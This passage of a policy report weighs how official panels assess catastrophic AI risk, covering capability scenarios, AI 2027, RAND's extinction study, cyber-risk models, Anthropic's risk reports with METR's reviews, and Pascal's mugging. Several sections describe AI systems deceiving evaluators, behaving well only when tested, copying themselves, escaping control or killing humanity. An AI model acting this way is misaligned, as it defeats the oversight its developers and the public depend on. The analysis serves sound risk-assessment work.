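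The scenarios differ in how AI scores on nine abilities, from language to handling physical objects. A score of 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024, the best systems scored 2 or 3 on every ability. In the fastest scenario, they score 5 on all but the two physical ones. Variants change particular abilities. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems reason well but can't retain what they learn on the job.

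Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios. The nine experts they interviewed mostly expected something like the two middle scenarios, but considered a much wider range plausible. Seven of the nine were also the chair or senior advisers of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, so the report's use of the scenarios adds little independent support.

The scenarios cover only AI capabilities. They include no cyberattacks or loss of control, so a minister who reads them learns how powerful AI might be in 2030 but not what could go wrong. The five scenarios in the UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also differ in whether AI remains controllable, how well malicious people exploit it, what happens to jobs and how far countries cooperate. With more assumptions changing at once, it is harder to tell which one is responsible for a bad outcome.

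Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and part of their range is already out of date. In the scenario where progress continues, by mid-2030 AI agents succeed in half of their attempts at software tasks that take a person 24 days. METR's figure for November 2026 was 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months. Even if "24 days" means 24 hours of work a day, agents improving at that rate would reach that level in about 16 months, or early 2028. METR used different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But the scenario in which progress largely halts after 2025 has already proved wrong, although progress could still stall later at a higher level.

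### *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario that traces the full path from AI capabilities to catastrophe is *AI 2027*, which was written outside any official body. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2027 its agents are better than the best human programmers, and China has stolen one of its models. Each generation of AI helps to build the next, until staff find evidence that the newest system is working against them.

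The story then has two endings. In one, the company carries on because it fears losing its lead, and in 2030 its AI kills humanity with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and replaces the system with one that people can understand better. Humanity survives, though a small group ends up with enormous power. Because the endings diverge at a human decision, a government reader can see where someone could have intervened.

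Readers can also check AI 2027 against events. Its authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace. Many people had taken the title as a forecast, but Kokotajlo's median estimate was already 2028 at publication. In December 2025 the group published a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. The group moved its estimates earlier again in spring 2026.

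The most detailed technical criticism came from a physicist who writes as titotal, and concerned the growth curve behind many of the early dates. Suppose the length of task that agents can complete doubles in *D* months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is

*D* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = *D* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*D*.

If the length of task that agents can handle first doubles in seven months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, agents can handle tasks of any length after 70 months, whether they start with one-minute tasks or day-long ones. The date therefore depends very little on what agents can do today but heavily on the 10%, since a 5% reduction would give 140 months instead. *AI 2027* accepted some of titotal's criticisms and later rebuilt its model. Hobbs and colleagues also assume in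 their fastest scenario that each doubling takes 10% less time, but they stop at 2030 and don't claim that the scenario is likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology", published the same month as *AI 2027*, disputes whether the catastrophe would happen at all, whereas Titotal's argument concerns when it would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies and institutions to take decades to absorb even very capable AI, so a system that excels at research would not quickly gain power over the world.

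An official panel could borrow the structure of *AI 2027* without its dates. It could set out the order of events, identify the decisions that matter and list the signs that the world was on that path. It would need to describe more than one route to disaster, because a single vivid story can seem likelier than it is, as critics of the IPCC's storylines pointed out.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

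RAND, an American research institute that advises governments, worked backwards from the worst outcome. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon began with the hypothesis that people are too numerous, too widely dispersed and too adaptable for AI to kill them all. They then looked for a scenario that would clearly prove this wrong. They examined three routes:

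- **Nuclear war.** The world has more than 12,000 warheads. Even if AI caused a war that used all of them, the researchers did not find that the blasts, fallout and cooling would reach everyone.
- **Engineered pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive. AI would then have to find and kill the survivors.
- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** AI could arrange the production of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does. Over a century, a tonne of sulphur hexafluoride causes about as much warming as 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A hundred million tonnes of it would therefore match roughly everything people emitted from 1850 to 2019. Current emissions of the gas are only about 9,000 tonnes a year, so production on that scale would be difficult to hide.

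In each case, the researchers concluded that AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to keep running without people to maintain it, and the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection. An assessment could use these as a list of things to watch. For instance, an AI system that still depends on human technicians for electricity and spare parts could not keep running for long if it killed them.

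Vermeer and colleagues could neither show that AI would definitely cause extinction by any of the three routes nor rule it out. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reported this as a finding that extinction was "highly unlikely" and that pandemics were a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. But the study tested whether a conclusive extinction scenario exists, and failing to find one among three routes doesn't establish how likely extinction is.

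The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, replied that the analysis started too late in the sequence of events. It argued that an AI in control of the world could order some people to kill others, and would have billions of years to finish. Survivors on remote islands are a serious obstacle to a sudden attack, but not to an AI with unlimited time. If this is right, the crucial question is whether AI could gain lasting control, which the RAND routes don't settle.

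Extinction is also a narrow criterion for a risk assessment. If a pandemic left 800,000 people alive, humanity would count as surviving under RAND's test, but the pandemic would still be the worst disaster in history. Vermeer and colleagues recommended spending on measures that would also reduce smaller catastrophes.

### Breaking a harm into steps

Researchers can go further than RAND did and estimate a probability for each condition. They have done this mostly for cyberattacks, because criminals were attacking computers long before AI could help them, and records of those attacks provide a baseline. In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts used AI models' results on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, to estimate probabilities for a risk model. One of these probabilities was 25% without a language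 model's help, and the experts estimated how much that help would change it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the approach to nine kinds of attack, following the method set out in its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They specified the attacker, the target and the damage, and divided the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics.
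2. They estimated the baseline without AI: how many attackers there are, how often each one attacks, how often an attack succeeds and how much damage a success does.
3. Experts estimated how each figure would change if attackers had an AI model with a given benchmark score. The researchers also had language models make estimates in the role of experts.
4. A computer repeatedly drew values from these estimates and multiplied them to get a range for the total damage.

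Small increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in expected damage in such a model. Suppose AI increases the number of attackers by 20%, attacks per attacker by 50%, the success rate by 30% and the damage per success by 10%. Expected damage then rises by a factor of 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.1, or about 2.6. A government can also use the model to see which factor contributes most, and therefore where a defence would help. The model's weakest step is inferring the behaviour of real criminals from a benchmark score, which still relies on judgment.

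Loss of control has no baseline, so experts would have to estimate every step from scratch. The invented example below has three steps, with a 90% interval for each.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| An advanced AI agent pursues a goal its developers would reject | 5–50% |
| If so, it gets beyond its developers' control | 2–20% |
| If so, nobody manages to regain control | 5–50% |

Each interval looks reasonable on its own, with a top value ten times the bottom, but combining the three gives a very wide range. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.005%, and multiplying the highest gives 5%, a thousand times as much.

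If the experts' errors in the three steps are unrelated, some of them should cancel out. If the uncertainty about each probability also follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the top of the combined 90% interval is 10^√3, or about 54, times the bottom. The interval then runs from 0.02% to 1.2%, with a median of 0.16%. But the errors may well be related. If agents turn out to be more capable than the experts expect, the second and third steps both become more likely, and perhaps the first does too. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the interval is again 0.005–5%.

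The median probability is 0.16% whether the errors are unrelated or move together, but the mean is about 0.33% in the first case and more than 1% in the second. For the 1,000-unit harm in the example at the start of the report, the expected loss would be about 3.3 units in the first case and more than 10 in the second, compared with 0.9 for the likelier harm. Someone who accepts these intervals should therefore give the unlikely harm more weight than the likelier one, even though much of the 90% interval lies below 0.09%, the probability at which the two expected losses are equal. Publishing only the product of the central estimates would leave out most of this information.

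Adding steps also lowers the estimate. A fourth step with an interval of 5–50% would cut the median to about 0.025%. The lower figure is correct if the disaster can't happen without the extra step. If it can, the analyst has made the risk look smaller just by describing it in more detail. The calculation also covers only one route to loss of control. An estimate of the total risk would have to add the other routes, including those nobody has thought of.

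### "Low" and "shown to be low"

AI companies have to judge these risks for models they already use. In August 2026 Anthropic published its second risk report, which covered February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, the company had raised its rating for misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

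Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case into eight claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that the company hasn't noticed. The report supports this claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, how the company trained these models, and its tests of them. It concludes from two of the arguments that such misalignment is "unlikely" and from the other two that it is only "somewhat unlikely".

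The combined strength of the four arguments depends largely on whether they could all fail for the same reason, as with the Large Hadron Collider's three safety arguments. Suppose a reader starts with even odds of hidden misalignment, and each argument divides those odds by three. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If all four would miss a model that behaves well whenever it might be being tested, they count as little more than one argument, and the probability falls only to about 25%. Anthropic lists a related limitation, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

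In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk was probably low, mainly because they judged that the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

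The reviewers did a relatively light review and relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Based on examples that the company had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Saying that a risk has been shown to be low is a stronger claim than giving a best guess that it is low, because it means that the methods would probably have revealed a high risk if there had been one. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the company's checks find nothing. If those checks catch 90% of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm, the probability falls to 0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9), or 1.1%. If they catch only 30%, it falls to 7.2%, even though the company would report the same clean result.

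A low rating that depends on a model's weak abilities may not hold for the next model, but a proven method of preventing misalignment might carry over. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the danger that AI speeds up AI research itself. The reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In a May review of the previous report, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the same danger.

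Outsiders can't fully check METR's judgment either. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since publishing the evidence might increase the risk METR was assessing. But a consensus panel that cites the result has to treat it as expert opinion, because the panel's readers can't examine the grounds for it.

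Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field isn't ready for outsiders to verify claims about AI risk. She says that companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Even an upper bound on the risk over the next few months is hard to defend.

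A panel that wanted to use METR's review could write, "Outside reviewers judged that the risk from one company's models was probably low in July 2026, mainly because the models lacked the necessary abilities. The reviewers were not confident that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk." Shortening this to "reviewers found the risk low" would omit the date and the reviewers' uncertainty.

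### What researchers want to measure next

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped set research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026), two of its lead writers, present the document as a complement to the *International AI Safety Report*. Many of the same people, including Bengio, worked on both.

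For loss of control, Casper and Mindermann prioritise tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and secure access for evaluators to the systems they assess. They also prioritise ways to verify that AI supervision of other AI works, since companies increasingly use it and the people nominally in charge may no longer understand it. They regard abilities and behaviour that undermine human control as both an obstacle to testing today and an early warning of a larger loss of control.

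Better tests would narrow some of the intervals in the three-step example more than others. For biological weapons, Casper and Mindermann want studies of how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, paired with thresholds for unacceptable risk. Researchers can do this by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. They can also test whether an agent can keep itself running, or inspect which physical systems it can reach. A model's goals are much harder to measure, because a deceptive model and an honest one may give evaluators the same answers.

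## Testing whether the weight given matches the stakes

Governments can't wait for better tests of AI and have to use the assessments they already have. A minister needs some way to judge whether a possible disaster got the attention it deserved. Counting pages helps a little, but three pages of vague alarm are worth less than one sentence with a number and a date. These eight questions are more useful, both for drafting an assessment and for judging one:

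1. Do the authors name the outcome? "Surprises" isn't a name, but "collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet" is.
2. Do they state its likelihood, or state that nobody knows it? A bound is enough. If they say nothing, readers will supply a number of their own.
3. Do they describe how bad it would be, on some scale such as metres, deaths or years to recover?
4. Do they give a pathway, so that a reader can see which step to block?
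5. Do they list signs to watch for?
6. Does the outcome appear in the summary, along with its likelihood and severity?
7. Do they record dissent, including what the dissenters think and roughly how many there are?
8. Do they connect the outcome to a decision that someone has to make?

### Sea level and loss of control, scored

| | High-end sea level, IPCC 2021 | Loss of control, *International AI Safety Report* 2026 | Loss of control, UN panel, July 2026 |
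|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes: a separate storyline | Yes: its own section | Yes: first point on AI agents |
| Likelihood | Partly: both "low-likelihood" and deeply uncertain | Yes: openly uncertain | No: only that the risk is growing |
| Severity | Yes: metres, with dates | Partly: extinction at the extreme, little below it | No: no scale of harm |
| Pathway | Yes: from broken ice shelves to retreating glaciers | Partly: three conditions, but not what happens next | Partly: deception that defeats tests |
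| Signs | Partly: in the chapter, not the summary | Yes: seven abilities, with progress on several | Partly: behaviour already seen, no thresholds |
| Summary | Yes: numbers and a curve | Partly: no likelihood or severity | Partly: a warning without a scale |
| Dissent | Partly: four methods side by side, in the chapter | Yes: both camps and their reasons, but not their size | No: no opposing view on this risk |
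| Decision | Yes: dates for long-lived infrastructure | Yes: what access and permissions to allow | Partly: liability and incident reporting in general terms |

The IPCC and the 2026 AI report each get five "yes" scores and three "partly" scores, but not for the same questions. The AI report is more candid about likelihood. Allan and colleagues describe Antarctic ice-sheet instability as both low-likelihood and deeply uncertain in a single sentence. Bengio and colleagues call the likelihood of losing control uncertain. They report that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

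Bengio and colleagues are also better at describing warning signs and informing decisions. They list abilities an AI could have, from deceiving people to copying itself, and report how far models had got. For example, models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. A ministry could also set rules on three features of a deployment that they say affect the danger: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do.

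The AI report does worse than the IPCC on severity. It gives no figure comparable to the IPCC's 1.6 metres of sea level rise by 2100, and it mentions extinction in the chapter but not in the executive summary. It could have included a severity scale without any probabilities: agents outside control for a week on one company's servers, for months across many networks, or permanently. The report does acknowledge that its pathway is incomplete, listing the lack of detailed threat models among its evidence gaps. In fairness, the IPCC could draw on the physics of ice and four ways of projecting sea level.

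The UN panel scores lowest, partly because it covered topics from endangered languages to electronic waste in about 40 pages. The September brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would score higher on likelihood, because it states the uncertainty, and on pathway, because it examines how the mechanisms behind a real incident could cause worse incidents.

I would not add up the scores, because an assessment that does well on seven questions but leaves the severity out of its summary can still fail most of its readers.

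### The case for more weight

Irreversible harm deserves extra weight even when its probability is the same as that of a reversible one. Suppose a government can let AI agents run its power grid now, or wait a year for a test that will show whether they are safe. Safe agents are worth 50 units. There is a 1% chance that they are unsafe, in which case the loss is 1,000 units. Waiting costs 2 units. The two choices are worth:

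- going ahead now: 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 39.5 units;
- waiting: 0.99 × 50 − 2 = 47.5 units.

The government should wait. If people could undo most of the damage, so that the loss was only 100 units, going ahead would be worth 48.5 units and the government shouldn't wait. Economists call the 8 units gained by waiting in the first case an option value. (Spending on precautions can be irreversible too, since nobody gets the money back from an unnecessary sea wall.)

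Sea-level rise is about as irreversible as anything governments face. Allan and colleagues have high confidence that sea level will stay elevated for thousands of years. They project, with low confidence, that it will rise 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5°C, and 19 to 22 metres with 5°C of warming.

Preparation also takes time. If a law takes two years to pass and the length of the tasks AI agents can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, that length will grow about a hundredfold before the law takes effect. If legislators wait for clear evidence about today's agents before acting, their law will apply to agents with very different abilities.

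A 0.1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 8 million expected deaths, or roughly seven years of deaths on the world's roads. Someone who thinks the risk deserves little space has to argue that the probability is far below 0.1%, rather than just "small", or that nothing anyone does would change it.

### The case for restraint

A panel can lose credibility by speculating. In 2007 one paragraph in the IPCC's nearly 1,000-page volume on impacts stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. The date came from a campaign group's report, which had drawn on press coverage of one glaciologist's remarks. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated. The paragraph damaged the reputation of the whole assessment, and an international body of science academies later reviewed the IPCC's procedures.

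But the authors erred by attaching a high likelihood to a claim with almost no evidence behind it. They would have risked much less by writing that some glaciologists feared rapid loss and that nobody had a sound estimate of the date. The episode is a better reason to be strict about the second question on the checklist than to leave outcomes out. Even careful warnings can do harm if they keep failing to come true, as NASA found after its ozone alarm.

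Measures against one disaster can also make another more likely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because it forbids the precautions as well as the thing they are meant to prevent. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors. Matthew Neidell and colleagues found that electricity prices rose, people used less heating, and more died in very cold weather. They estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident.

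AI has the same problem. A government worried about losing control of AI might allow only a few companies to build the most capable systems. The United Nations report warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture". It also notes that developers who release a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can do almost nothing to prevent misuse afterwards. Suppose a licensing scheme halves a 1% chance of the 1,000-unit harm, which reduces expected harm by 5 units. If it also raises the chance of a lasting dictatorship, a loss of 400 units, from 1% to 3%, it adds 8 units of expected harm and does more harm than good. If the chance rises only to 2%, the scheme adds 4 units and is worth having. An assessor who applies the eight questions to loss of control should therefore apply them to concentrated power as well.

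In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Sunstein defended choosing the option with the least bad worst case in some situations where nobody can assign probabilities and one of the possible outcomes is catastrophic.

### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can outweigh any small probability, expected-loss reasoning seems to justify almost anything. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this problem with a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal refuses because he thinks there may be a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting back ten times the money, but a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times as much.

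The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal values 2,000 such days exactly twice as much as 1,000, with no upper limit. He puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days (10¹⁸), so the expected gain is

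10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 days,

and Pascal hands over the wallet.

If Pascal made a mistake, he made it after the first offer. Until then, he gave larger promises lower probabilities, which protected him. He then agreed to a single probability for every promise, so the mugger only had to promise more. A limit on how much Pascal could value happy days would also have protected him, just as a limit on utility removes the infinity in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

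In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argued that people may treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, and suggested a personal threshold of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The probability that Pascal's mugger will keep his promise is just below that threshold, so Pascal could refuse to hand over his wallet. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed a far higher threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day.

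Whether a risk falls below any such threshold depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. A disaster with a 0.05% chance is above Buffon's limit. If it could happen in ten equally likely ways, each has a 0.005% chance and falls below the limit, so an analyst who considered them separately would dismiss the disaster. A panel that uses a threshold should apply it to the disaster's total probability.

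Hayden Wilkinson defends the other side in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). "Fanaticism" here means the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous good is better than a modest good for certain. A version of the argument goes like this:

1. Start with one happy day for certain.
2. Offer a trade that cuts the chance of the reward by 1% of its current value and makes the reward ten times as large. This looks like an improvement.
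3. Repeat the trade about 3,700 times. The chance is now below 10⁻¹⁶ and the reward is unimaginably large.
4. If every trade was an improvement, and being better carries over from one step to the next, the final gamble beats the certain day.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say that at some step a 1% cut in the chance of the reward outweighs any increase in its size. Both claims are hard to believe, and philosophers haven't settled which to accept.

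*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his expected utilities, and they discuss how far this would help him avoid being mugged again. Here the chance of a mistake is a reason to distrust an astronomical benefit, whereas in the earlier correction for flawed safety arguments it raised the estimate of a tiny risk.

Most of this has little bearing on the risks the panels assess. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100 is tens of trillions of times Pascal's probability, and the objection to it is that the evidence is poor. A 1% risk that a government can reduce by a tenth isn't a case of Pascal's mugging either. For the 1,000-unit harm, that reduction prevents 1 unit of expected harm, which is worth comparing with the cost as usual.

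The Pascal's mugging problem arises again when analysts count everyone who might ever live. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of human extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could be worth more than saving a billion lives. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the story to a present-day pub, where the mugger wants a pint. This time the mugger's argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic, though tiny, chances that an everyday action will affect it, so it doesn't need magic.

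A panel can report the probability, the harm to people now alive and whether humanity could recover, and let readers decide how much possible future people should count. It shouldn't build that value judgment into an expected loss without saying so.

### Policies that hold up under disagreement

Governments may not have to settle the probability before they act. "AI as Normal Technology" (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares the view that AI is an important but ordinary technology that spreads slowly with the view that it is a potential superintelligence that people might not be able to control. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defences against the dangers in one view can worsen those in the other. Compromising doesn't help, because half of each policy may not work whichever view is right.

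They recommend resilience, which means acting now to make society better able to handle whatever happens. Some of their measures, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems, would help whichever view is right. They reject "nonproliferation", or keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because they think it is hard to enforce and leaves everyone dependent on a few points of failure. They favour competition and open models, but accept that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

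In November 2025 the two of them published a statement of common ground with several people who worked on *AI 2027* and who expect something much closer to the second view. The two groups agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, that AI should not control critical systems, that transparency and auditing are beneficial, and that governments should get better at tracking the industry. The list is useful because the signatories disagree about much else.

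Still, choosing only policies that work on both views isn't neutral about probability. Suppose one policy gains 2 units whichever view is right. Another gains 100 units if loss of control is a real danger and costs 5 units if it isn't. With *p* as the probability of real danger, the second policy is better when

100*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 2,

or when *p* is above about 6.7%. A government that always picks the safe compromise is acting as if *p* were lower than that. The approach is a good way to find the first measures to adopt, but it can't show that those measures are enough.

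An assessment body that is not allowed to recommend policy could still use the idea by separating measures that help on every serious view from those that are worthwhile only if a disputed probability is high enough. It could also say roughly how high that probability would need to be.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common criticism that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI already does. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, then rated how worried they were about various risks.

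The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. People were much more concerned about the present harms whichever headlines they had read. Emma Hoes announced the result in a post that called existential risk "sci-fi doom". The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* took this as a sign that any bias she had was against the result.

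This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim. But the experiments measured what people said after reading a few headlines, not what they paid attention to over months or how legislators spent their time. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Using news, social media and surveys, Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) found that attention to climate change fell as the Covid-19 pandemic took over, but worry about it didn't. News editors and ministers ration attention, so one risk could still crowd out another in their work. Olivia Le Poidevin's Reuters story on the UN panel's July report opened with the lack of any guarantee against catastrophic harm. The risk section of the panel's own executive summary begins with harms that are already happening, including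 sexual abuse images and deaths linked to chatbots.

Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN panel's brief sidelined corporate liability. Testing this would require an experiment that gives officials different accounts of the same incident and compares the remedies they propose. A survey of the public could not test it, because the complaint is about which remedies officials consider.

Space and staff time are limited, even if public concern isn't. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope partly because the UN panel would cover the wider field. In July the UN panel listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among the planned subjects of its thematic briefs. Its first brief was instead on loss of control, after an incident made that subject urgent. This one choice is weak evidence, but the critics will have stronger evidence if briefs on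 the other subjects keep being delayed.
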